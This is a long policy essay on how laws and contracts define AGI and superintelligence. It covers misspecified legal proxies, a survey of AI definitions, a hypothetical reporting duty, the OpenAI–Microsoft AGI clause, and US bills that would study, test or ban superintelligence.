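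The Institute for Law & AI's review uses this history to illustrate "governance misspecification", in which lawmakers regulate a proxy for what they care about, and the proxy is poor from the start or becomes poor after the technology changes. The review links the 195 figure to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. That can't be quite right, because the arrangement began in 1996, two years after the Bureau had replaced the figure.

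Another of the review's examples is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The drafters wanted to keep these weapons out of space, but the Soviet Union then developed a system that could send a nuclear warhead into space and bring it down before it had completed a full orbit. The review treats this as a loophole, which makes it a case of misfit. The wording is also somewhat ambiguous, because one could argue that a warhead on an orbital path is in orbit even if it leaves early. Nobody needed to settle whether a partial orbit counted until someone built such a weapon.

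The review also cites work by the legal scholar Ryan Calo on American rules for drones and self-driving cars in the early 2010s. Some definitions covered too much and others too little, and lawmakers repealed some of the laws. A state legislature can do that fairly quickly, but changing a treaty requires the agreement of other governments, including any that benefit from a loophole in it.

### A hundred legal texts on AI

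These examples were chosen because they are failures, so they don't show how often definitions go wrong. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wayne Law Review, 2025) examined a hundred laws, strategies and international statements on AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Thirty-two didn't define AI. Most of those were strategies or declarations, where a missing definition may not matter much, but Weitzel says that some binding laws had no definition either.

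Weitzel also found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would cover a sundial or a cheap calculator. Some definitions cover any "engineered" system, which would include a sundial because people build sundials on scientific principles. A court would probably refuse to call a sundial AI, because judges tend to read a definition with the defined term in mind. It is harder to predict how a court would treat a word processor that suggests the end of a sentence. Weitzel argues that the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system covers Microsoft Word.

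Thirty-six of the texts defined AI partly by its resemblance to humans. Weitzel thinks this is the wrong test for regulators, who should care whether a system is powerful. His example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that looked for keywords and replied with stock phrases. Its script took up only a page and a half, yet it convinced many people it was intelligent. A test of human likeness could cover ELIZA but miss a powerful system that doesn't resemble a human.

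He suggests that a law could reduce this problem by treating human intelligence as a minimum, so that the law also covers superhuman systems. That works for a machine that is better than people at everything, but not for one that is far better at designing viruses and can't hold a conversation.

A law that used the phrase "most economically valuable work" would need to specify the year whose work it meant, because work changes as machines take it over. Weitzel illustrates the problem by joking that, under OpenAI's definition, AGI arrived in the Victorian era, since machines had by then taken over most of the work that people did in 1700. His joke is less persuasive as a reading of the definition, because a steel plough isn't "highly autonomous", as he half concedes in a footnote.

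He also observes that vague definitions discourage cautious developers and may attract bold ones, who can exploit the vagueness. If developers make the initial decision about whether they have built AGI, careful companies will report systems they didn't have to, while reckless ones will interpret the definition to avoid reporting. The agency would then receive reports mainly from the companies that concern it least.

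### One duty and five systems

To see how the three terms would work in a law, suppose the parliament wants a warning before anyone releases a system that could help to kill large numbers of people or cripple a country's infrastructure, or that could speed up AI development too much for officials to keep up. Developers are about to release five systems:

- The hacker is a broad model that finds and exploits software flaws better than nearly any human expert, but it forgets everything when a session ends, so it is bad at most jobs.
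- The biology tool designs dangerous viruses and can do nothing else.
- The free model chats, translates and writes code, none of it well, and anyone can download it.
- The costly worker does every job as well as the median person who does it, for ten times the wage. Officials have checked that a criminal could get the same help more cheaply by hiring people.
- The research group is two hundred agents, each of which does one small part of AI research. Together they design and train better models.

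Given its purpose, the law should cover the hacker, the biology tool and the research group, and leave out the other two. The table applies two readings of each term. One reading of "human-level AI" requires an AI to pass Nilsson's employment test in full. The other, from a definition in the Institute for Law & AI's review, requires an AI to be able to replace a human and be as cheap as one.

| Reading | Hacker | Biology tool | Free model | Costly worker | Research group | Wrongly covered | Wrongly missed |
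|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI: a mind (Searle) | No | No | No | No | No | 0 | 3 |
| Strong AI: full range of human intelligence (Kurzweil) | No | No | No | Yes | No | 1 | 3 |
| Human-level AI: can do all jobs (Nilsson) | No | No | No | Yes | No | 1 | 3 |
| Human-level AI: can replace a human at the same cost | No | No | No | No | No | 0 | 3 |
| AGI: broad range of tasks, done satisfactorily (ISO/IEC) | Yes | No | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
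| AGI: outperforms humans at most valuable work (OpenAI) | No | No | No | No | No | 0 | 3 |

The top row assumes that Searle is right. If he is wrong, any of the five might have a mind.

Five of the six readings cover none of the systems that the parliament was worried about. The main ISO/IEC sense of AGI does better because it requires so little. It covers the hacker, but also the costly worker, and might cover the free model, depending on what "satisfactory" means. Whether it covers the research group is unclear. AI research involves many kinds of task, such as programming, statistics and writing, but two hundred agents may not be one "system". Weitzel found that 48 of his hundred texts used the word "system" and none defined it. If a company split its research group into separately sold agents, it would be doing what a buyer could do in the 1990s by combining computers that were each below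 the limit into a cluster well above it.

Adding up the mistakes ignores how much they differ in seriousness. If the law wrongly covers the free model, some volunteers have to fill in a form, but if it misses the biology tool, people could die. Weitzel recommends choosing which way to err, for example by covering too much in a law on autonomous weapons and too little in one on telemarketing. On that basis, the ISO/IEC reading is probably the best of the six for a duty to report, even though it covers some systems it shouldn't. It would be a poor choice for a ban, because it could needlessly take the costly worker and possibly the free model off the market.

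The counts also depend on the law's purpose. If the parliament wanted early notice of job losses, it would most need to hear about the costly worker, since the price might fall, and missing the biology tool would not matter. The five systems are invented to separate the terms, so they can't show how often real laws would make these mistakes. A real model that is dangerous at hacking might well be good at most other things too, and then more of the readings would cover it.

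### Whether ambiguous terms cause badly scoped duties

In the Institute for Law & AI's review, Maas argues that the many competing definitions of terms like "AGI" may make it harder to write duties for specific actors that are neither over- nor underinclusive. His conclusion seems right, but the number of definitions isn't the main reason, because choosing one wouldn't solve the problem. In the example, the parliament could write the definition from any row of the table into the law and still miss the biology tool.

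Later in the same review, Maas gives a better reason: safety depends on a system's effects on society and whether it has dangerous capabilities, and a system can have these without being general or human-like. This argument would hold even if everyone agreed on what "AGI" meant.

Ambiguity still does damage, partly because it makes it harder to notice that a term doesn't fit what lawmakers want to regulate. One member of parliament may vote for a law on "AGI" with the hacker in mind, and another with the costly worker in mind. If they had needed to agree on a definition, they might have noticed that no single one covered both the hacker and the biology tool and left out the rest.

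Ambiguity can occasionally help, because a judge can interpret an unclear word in light of the law's purpose. She might decide, for instance, that the research group is one system, but she could hardly call a tool with a single use "general", however dangerous it is.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that if the word "AI" doesn't refer to a unified class of technologies, policy meant to govern "AI" will "systematically (and necessarily) fail". They distinguish between the word having no settled set of things it refers to, there being no agreed criteria for what counts as AI, and the things called AI having no common nature. They note that none of these implies the others.

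The word "necessarily" overstates the claim. Poisons have no common nature either, since they damage the body in unrelated ways, but a legislature can list the ones that shops may not sell to children. Legislators can set criteria without discovering what all the things a statute covers have in common. Luccioni and LaCroix's argument is stronger when applied to laws that supply no criteria and rely on the term alone.

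### Vague words and criminal penalties

The three-sentence law makes it a crime not to report, and courts are stricter about vague wording when someone might go to prison. In the United States, a law that is too vague can violate the constitutional right to due process. Schuett quotes the Supreme Court's 1926 test, under which a law is invalid if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning" and disagree about how it applies. The case concerned an Oklahoma statute that punished state contractors for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Contractors couldn't tell which of several wages was the current rate or where the locality ended.

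A director on trial for not reporting an AGI could make much the same argument. She could cite the *Nature* Comment's claim that human-level intelligence had already arrived, and ARC Prize's later refusal to call a more capable model AGI. She could say that an ordinary person can only guess if specialists disagree that much.

The prosecutor might answer that most words have borderline cases, and that a defendant whose own case is clear can't usually complain about them. A man who drives a lorry through the park, for example, can't escape a fine by asking whether roller skates are vehicles. But this argument only works when there is a clear case, and nobody has yet produced a system that the experts accept as AGI.

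The parliament could punish only people who *knew* that their system was AGI. This would protect honest mistakes, but it would also make convictions rare, since a director could say that she had read the literature and sincerely believed otherwise. Alternatively, the law could punish only companies that ignore a letter from the agency telling them that their system is AGI. Companies would then not have to guess whether their system qualifies. But the agency would need to know about the system before sending the letter, and it was supposed to learn about such systems through the duty to report.

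Replacing prison with a fine would help in the United States, because courts there generally accept more vagueness in civil rules. It might help less in the EU, where the principle of legal certainty, as Schuett describes it, entitles people to know precisely what the rules require of them. He doesn't limit the principle to criminal law.

### Why "reasonable" works

The law copes with many imprecise words. Drivers must take reasonable care and ministries protect the environment, although nobody can define "reasonable" or "environment" exactly. Schuett considers the objection that the law could treat "AI" the same way, and gives two replies. First, vagueness is a matter of degree, and he thinks "AI" is close to the extreme. Second, if legislators leave the meaning to the courts, the courts face the same problem.

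His second reply is weaker. Courts might be better at solving the problem because they see real cases one at a time, and he accepts that lawyers from common law countries may prefer this. Their success with "AGI" would depend on whether the conditions that make "reasonable" workable are present.

A driver who is unsure what reasonable care means can look to thousands of court decisions about careless driving and to the published rules of the road. The people who judge her have mostly driven cars themselves, and if she is still unsure, she can slow down. Every driver owes the duty, so "reasonable" determines only how carefully she must drive, whereas the definition of "AGI" would determine whether a company had any duty at all.

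"The environment" works for a different reason. Legislators seldom attach a penalty to the word itself, and instead have an agency turn it into measurable limits, as with the factory's permit.

Courts have very little to guide them in applying the term "AGI". There are hardly any decided cases, and more would accumulate slowly, because only a few companies build the most capable systems and each new system differs from the last. Judges and jurors have no experience of building such systems. The experts who might advise them disagree about what the term means, and there is no accepted way to measure AGI.

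A legislature could reduce doubt about whether a system counts as "AGI" by setting up an agency to publish worked examples and give developers binding answers before release. If the duty were only to file a report, a developer still in doubt could file one anyway, much as a driver unsure what speed is safe can slow down. So "AGI" might be tolerable as the trigger for a duty that is easy to meet, if a competent agency administered it. It would be much worse as the trigger for a ban, since a developer in doubt could be sure of complying only by abandoning the product.

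These institutions would reduce ambiguity, but they can't correct a definition that covers the wrong systems. If the maker of the biology tool asked such an agency for a ruling, the agency could correctly rule that the tool wasn't AGI, and the maker could release it the same day without reporting anything.

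## The AGI clause in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

For nearly seven years, a real contract made rights worth billions of dollars depend on AGI. In 2019 Microsoft agreed to fund OpenAI in return for a licence that would end if AGI arrived. The two companies later changed who would decide whether it had arrived, reportedly changed the test as well, and in April 2026 replaced the trigger with fixed dates. The 2019 contract became public only because of a lawsuit, and the companies have published only summaries of the later agreements. Other terms come from press reports, which are weaker evidence.

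### The licence that AGI would end

OpenAI needed a lot of computing power in 2019 and did not want to build a product to pay for it. According to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, Microsoft invested $1 billion and supplied computing infrastructure in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI announced that it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) writes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, under the clause, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would be void if OpenAI achieved AGI.

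OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity, and a licence without the AGI clause could have given AGI to one large company. OpenAI had already warned investors that ordinary returns might not mean much after AGI. In a 2018 term sheet, described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), it told them to think of an investment as a donation, since it would be hard to know what role money would play by then.

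The 2019 contract ran to 36 pages and defined AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's Charter does. Outsiders could guess this from the Charter, but they couldn't check until May 2026, when the contract became public as a trial exhibit (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early. The companies had opposite interests in how to read the definition. In the imaginary country where desk work earns most of the wages but takes less than half of the hours, a machine that did only desk work would have ended the licence if work were measured by wages, but not if it were measured by hours. OpenAI would therefore have wanted to count wages, and Microsoft hours.

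This reverses the incentive in the three-sentence law, because OpenAI had a reason to claim that it had built AGI, not to deny it.

### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies used a different test for AGI. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled. The total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given investors. Neither company had disclosed the agreement.

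Accounts of the report differ on whether this test replaced the old definition or added to it. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. The Ars Technica article reposted on SoylentNews mentions only the profits. A reader there joked that, by that standard, Coca-Cola's jingle about teaching the world to sing had become AGI more than twenty years ago. The joke is a fair criticism of a test based only on profit, but the jingle would fail the two-part test because it can't do anyone's job. A program that earned $100 billion by designing medicines but could do nothing else would fail it too.

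The phrase "ability to generate" also makes the test less exact than it looks, because deciding whether a system can make $100 billion in profit requires a forecast. OpenAI could have released a new system and argued the same day that it would earn that much over the next decade, and Microsoft could have answered that competitors would force the price down, though neither argument is about how intelligent the system is. An accountant could apply a test of past profits, but such a test would have put AGI many years away, because OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

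Still, the test made some sense for an investment. Investors usually care more about getting their return than about whether a machine can think, and a clause that preserved their rights until they could expect that return would protect them. Because the test was narrower than the Charter's, it favoured Microsoft. Like the Charter's wording, it would not cover the biology tool, so it would be no use in a law meant to warn of dangerous systems.

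### The dispute in 2025

By mid-2025 the companies were negotiating again. OODA Loop, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI executives, including chief executive Sam Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that such a benchmark could be reached, and his company wanted to remove the clause. The article on SoylentNews says the talks had become acrimonious partly because the two sides could not agree on what AGI meant.

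It's hard to see how OpenAI could have been close to AGI if it first had to show $100 billion in profits. The executives may have been relying on the word "ability". Or the contract may have contained more than one definition, each with different consequences, or one of the reports may have been wrong in some detail. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without the text of the contract.

The companies were bargaining over more than the meaning of AGI. OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit business and needed Microsoft's approval. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, an article in The Verge, says OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it didn't finish restructuring by the end of the year. So Microsoft could threaten to withhold its approval, and OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI. OpenAI's threat could be useful even if it was legally unsound, as long as Microsoft couldn't be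 sure that a court would reject it. A clear definition of AGI would therefore have made the clause less useful in the negotiations.

### A panel to check the declaration

OpenAI (2025) announced the result on 28 October in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft approved the restructuring and held about 27% of the new company. An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI.

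The panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration of AGI, but under the published terms it had no role until OpenAI made a declaration. The terms also didn't say who would sit on the panel, who would appoint them or what definition they would apply. If the panel had needed to apply the wording of the 2019 contract to the system that does only desk work, its members would have had to choose between wages and hours, as a judge would, and three other experts might have chosen differently. A panel can settle a dispute between two companies that have agreed to accept its answer, but it wouldn't help a third company that wanted to know, before training a model, whether the model would count as AGI.

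Commentators can change the standard by accident. Fortune described OpenAI's public definition as covering most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks, done as well as a human or better. The Charter doesn't use the word "cognitive", and it requires AGI to outperform humans, not just match them. OpenAI itself had used an even looser definition that April in its counterclaims against Elon Musk. OpenAI (2025) described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans", which literally covers a chess computer because it doesn't specify the tasks.

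The published summary was also inconsistent about the trigger. Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted "until" AGI, other terms lasted until the panel *verified* AGI, and one restriction applied before anyone had *declared* it. If OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had agreed in September, Microsoft would have kept its research rights until September, but its exclusive rights might already have ended. The full contract may specify when they would end.

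The restriction that applied until AGI was declared was the part of the contract most like a modern AI law. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds". OpenAI described these as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models, but didn't publish the figures. A compute threshold is practical for a rule that Microsoft must obey from day to day, because its engineers can estimate a model's training compute before they start training, but not its generality.

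OpenAI still gained from a broad reading of AGI, because verification of AGI would end the revenue share and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. But Microsoft had less to lose than before, because its rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. It also owned part of OpenAI, so the value of its shares would, very roughly, make up for some of any payments it lost.

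In February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published a joint statement to reassure people that their existing deal still stood. They said the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they did not publish the definition. The public still has only the 2019 wording and press reports about the 2023 test, so it can't tell which was in force that February, or whether both were.

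### Dates instead of AGI

Two months later the companies rewrote the deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would break their contract. Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that Microsoft hinted at a challenge but took no legal action. OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, published on 27 April, that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

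| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Whether that licence is exclusive | Yes, until AGI | No |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
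| Compute thresholds for AGI that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's property | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, reached the same conclusion. That seems right for the payments and the main licence. It is less certain for the bottom two rows, which the announcement doesn't cover, because the unpublished text could still contain an AGI trigger for them.

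OpenAI lost the chance to end its payments early by reaching AGI, but the cap limits what it can owe, and it may now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence, but it stopped paying OpenAI a share (20%, according to The Decoder) of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models, and it no longer had to worry about a declaration of AGI.

Five months after the April deal, following the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president said he thought AGI had arrived. Under the October terms, a formal declaration that it had would have gone to the panel. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report on the April deal, gives OpenAI's revenue share as 20%, so the panel's decision would have determined which company kept $2 billion of every $10 billion in revenue covered by the share. Under the April terms, the payments stay the same even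 if the companies disagree about whether Astra is AGI.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated $38 million to it, also tried to use the limit on Microsoft's licence. He sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024, claiming that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside the licence (Musk, 2024). This claim required a much broader reading of AGI than OpenAI's, since GPT-4 was a long way from doing most of the world's paid work. He was also asking a court to decide whether AGI had been reached, although he was not a party to the contract and it apparently left that decision to OpenAI.

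Musk filed a second complaint that August, which HackerNoon (2024) published. The case went to trial in federal court in April 2026, but AGI was not its main subject. The Verge lists breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment among the claims. In closing, Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI's turn to profit had breached the trust created by Musk's donations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Jurors can decide whether a charity misused a donation without deciding whether any of its software is AGI. The title of Drew's article, *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*, suggests that observers still saw how much the case had to do with AGI.

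The jury was advisory, and the judge made the final ruling. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that on 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the court dismissed the claims. Because the verdict depended on when Musk should have sued, it does not indicate how a court would interpret the definition.

The trial made some of the evidence public, including the 2019 contract, which came out in early May, shortly after the companies had apparently dropped the clause. The founders' emails also show that they used the terms interchangeably. Altman proposed creating "the first general AI" in June 2015, Musk wrote of "strong AI" that November, and by the following April he was writing of "safe AGI". All three phrases described the purpose of the same organisation, and nobody seems to have been confused until one of the terms was written into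 a contract.

### How far the lesson carries

OpenAI and Microsoft had expensive lawyers and strong reasons to word the clause carefully, yet they still seem to have found AGI unworkable as a trigger. This is decent evidence against putting the term in a statute. But it's only one case, and OpenAI never made a declaration under the clause, so no panel or judge had to interpret the definition. The dispute over Amazon might also have forced a new deal in April even if the companies had defined AGI well.

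OpenAI and Microsoft could also change the clause by agreement, which the people bound by a statute can't do. When the profit test or the panel no longer suited them, their chief executives could negotiate a replacement, with shares, cloud contracts or a cap on payments as compensation. A company that thinks a statute misdefines AGI can only lobby the legislature or go to court, and it has to obey the law in the meantime. If the definition is too narrow, the people whom a dangerous system might harm can't renegotiate it either.

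Microsoft and OpenAI eventually replaced AGI with dates in their contract. They could do so because they were dividing money and access, which can both end on a chosen day. Legislators worried about dangerous systems can't do the same. A duty to report dangerous systems that began in 2032 would come too late for one released in 2029, and after 2032 the law would still have to define which systems were dangerous.

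## Bills, treaty drafts and accords that name AGI or superintelligence

In the United States, recent bills and official statements have mostly used "superintelligence" instead of "AGI". The word's legal effect ranges from setting what officials study to determining whether someone could go to prison for 20 years.

### A committee to study AGI

The US defence authorisation act for 2026 names AGI, without defining it, in the duties of a new "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". The members, who are mostly senior defence officials, must meet at least every three months, study technologies that could enable AGI, assess whether rival countries are pursuing it, and report by 31 January 2027. An earlier Senate bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial*, proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee"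 with the same co-chairs and deadline.

The officials' first duty is to make policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that approach or achieve AGI. Read literally, this phrase stops covering a system once somebody builds it, because the system then exists. The officials will presumably take it to mean more advanced than anything that existed when Congress passed the act, but a company facing a fine would have good reason to argue for the literal reading.

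### A definition that binds nobody

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, does define "artificial superintelligence". The term means AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all of three characteristics:

- It can enable software to work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
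- It can enable software to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can enable software to "potentially exhibit the capacity" to modify itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control", posing unprecedented risks to humanity.

The second condition is a low bar for superintelligence, because a machine that only equalled humans in most domains would meet it but fall far short of Bostrom's definition. The third contains two hedges, "potentially" and "could plausibly", and the words about easy modification make all three conditions easier to meet. One official might decide that a good coding agent with access to its own software already qualifies, while another might want proof that the risk was unprecedented.

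That would be a serious fault in a ban, but no company's duty under this bill depends on the definition. The duties fall on anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies an "advanced" system for commercial use. A system is advanced if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The developer would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that training produces) on request. Anyone who failed to do this, or released a system without doing it, would pay at least $1 million a day.

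Superintelligence comes up again only in the instructions to the Secretary of Energy, whose programme must help Congress judge whether AI could reach it and, if it seems likely to arise, propose options that could include nationalisation. The drafters used the vague term for officials' advice and a measurable one for companies' duties. This seems sensible, but the measurable term can still pick out the wrong systems. A company that trained a film generator with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to give access to its files. The maker of the biology tool from the earlier example, which can only design dangerous viruses, would have no duty if training the tool took fewer operations than the threshold.

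The Secretary could propose a better definition of "advanced", but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. The U.S. Senate bill was still a proposal in February 2026.

Another of the bill's definitions, that of a "loss-of-control scenario", covers too much. It includes any scenario in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that writes 300 words when the user asked for 200 arguably meets it. No penalty depends on this definition either, so the worst result would be misleading statistics about dangerous incidents.

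### A ban with prison sentences

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter bill. On 3 September 2026, they announced that it would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had made safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They had not yet released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They introduced the bill twenty days later. Individuals who violated it could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.

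The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described the AI they want to ban in more than one way. Their short summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their 23 September press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that "exceeds" humans across "most domains".

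This difference determines whether the costly worker, which does every job as well as the median person for ten times the wage, counts as a superintelligence. It does under the summary, because it matches humans across a broad range of tasks, but not under the press release, because it doesn't exceed them. The summary's wording is close to the main ISO/IEC definition of AGI, which requires only satisfactory performance on a broad range of tasks, while the press release's is closer to OpenAI's definition. A court would apply the words of the act, not those of a press release, but members of Congress who had read different descriptions could think they were voting for different bans.

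Both descriptions have a second branch, which covers systems capable of disempowering humanity. This branch doesn't require breadth, so in principle it could cover a specialised system. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an AP report, describes it as the ability to "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The biology tool might design a virus that could kill everyone, but it can't plan or execute anything, so this wording wouldn't cover it. The press release omits "plan and execute", so it might.

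A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, with scientific advisers, would enforce the ban. Its tasks would include supervising the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the same AP report.

### Breaking the law without knowing it

Suppose the ban passed with the press release's wording, and a company trained a model that it expected to outperform people in 40% of domains, but tests showed that the figure was 55%. The company would already have broken the law, because the law forbids *developing* superintelligence. Its lawyers couldn't have warned it, because nobody can reliably predict all of a model's abilities before training it.

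This is the main legal objection to defining a ban by its outcome. Waiting for the outcome makes even less sense under the second branch. Testers can check whether a model writes good contracts, but they can't safely check whether it could overthrow the government. A cautious official might ban a model on suspicion, while a sceptical one might demand proof that wouldn't exist until the disaster had happened.

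The law often punishes outcomes, and people usually manage to obey. Murder law doesn't list every way to kill someone, but everyone knows roughly which acts are dangerous and can avoid them. An AI developer can't avoid building a superintelligence as easily, because training one might look like training an ordinary good model until near the end.

One reply is that a court would punish only developers with a guilty state of mind. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. But recklessness roughly means knowingly taking a serious risk, so even this standard would protect a developer who had no reason to expect the result.

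It might not protect the largest companies, which say openly what they are trying to build. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) quotes Altman as saying of OpenAI that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". A prosecutor could read that to a jury. The defence could answer, perhaps correctly, that Altman and the statute meant different things by "superintelligence".

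### Banning precursors

Another reply, which Sanders and Casar's bill also adopts, is to ban abilities that would appear before superintelligence does. According to Reason, the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and one that involves getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Casar has said the bill would also halt the capacity to develop biochemical weapons, Orlando Advocate reports.

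Testers can look for these abilities while a model is still in training, and the developer can stop the training if they find one. The developer may still be surprised, but probably sooner, and before the model can disempower anyone.

Named capabilities also suit the parliament in the earlier example better than any definition of AGI did. A ban like this would probably cover the hacker, the biology tool and the research group of two hundred agents, which are the three systems the parliament wanted to hear about. It would probably leave the free model, which does nothing well, legal. It would also ban the costly worker, which the parliament had no reason to worry about, because AI research is one of the jobs that system can do.

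The drawback is that the ban would cover products people already use. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If that is true, developing them would become illegal when the law took effect. Because the bill also covers possession and funding, a firm that had downloaded such a model could be breaking the law, as could an investor who paid for its next version.

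Reason treats this as a flaw, but the sponsors could fairly reply that they intended it, since they call the race to build such systems "unacceptable" and want to pause it. That reply changes what they are asking of voters, however. Because many people rely on these precursors and nobody has superintelligence yet, someone could reasonably support a ban on superintelligence but oppose a ban on the precursors.

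Naming a capability doesn't remove all the vagueness either. Reason reports that in November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration. People could disagree about whether doubling the speed counts as "greatly" accelerating research. And if the six characteristics are only examples, not the whole list, a prosecutor could argue that a good memory "could lead to" superintelligence too.

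Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement. The larger bill uses that phrase once without defining it, but the skinny bill would have to define it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes recursive self-improvement as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". If Congress used those words, the owner of the research group could continue as before by paying an engineer to click "approve" before each new version.

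### Banning what goes into a system

Other drafts do not base the duty on a system's abilities. Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty that names superintelligence as its target but regulates compute. Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much compute it will use, and so whether the treaty's rules will apply.

A draft U.S. Senate bill (2026) would impose a moratorium on building new AI data centres. Builders know whether they are building a data centre, so they wouldn't break this law by accident. But the moratorium could block a centre meant only for running the free model, and it would not by itself stop anyone from training a superintelligence in an existing centre.

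The draft quotes the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". This wording is clear enough for a petition, since signing it creates no legal duty. In a statute, someone would have to decide which scientists to ask, how many of them make a broad consensus, and whether a 55% majority in an opinion poll counts as strong buy-in. The draft bill avoids these questions because it cites superintelligence as a reason for the moratorium but regulates buildings.

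### When the government calls all AI superintelligence

The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence". In the same speech, Common Dreams reports, he announced that government documents would replace "artificial" with "super" because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. Casar replied that superintelligence could kill countless people and that Trump wanted to encourage it. The two men disagree about regulation, but they were also using the word "superintelligence" differently.

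A week later he signed an executive order to that effect, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. They don't have to alter existing regulations or contracts, and the order doesn't change the wording of statutes. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the order defines SI as covering the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI. A number-plate reader that meets the statutory definition therefore also counts as SI under the order.

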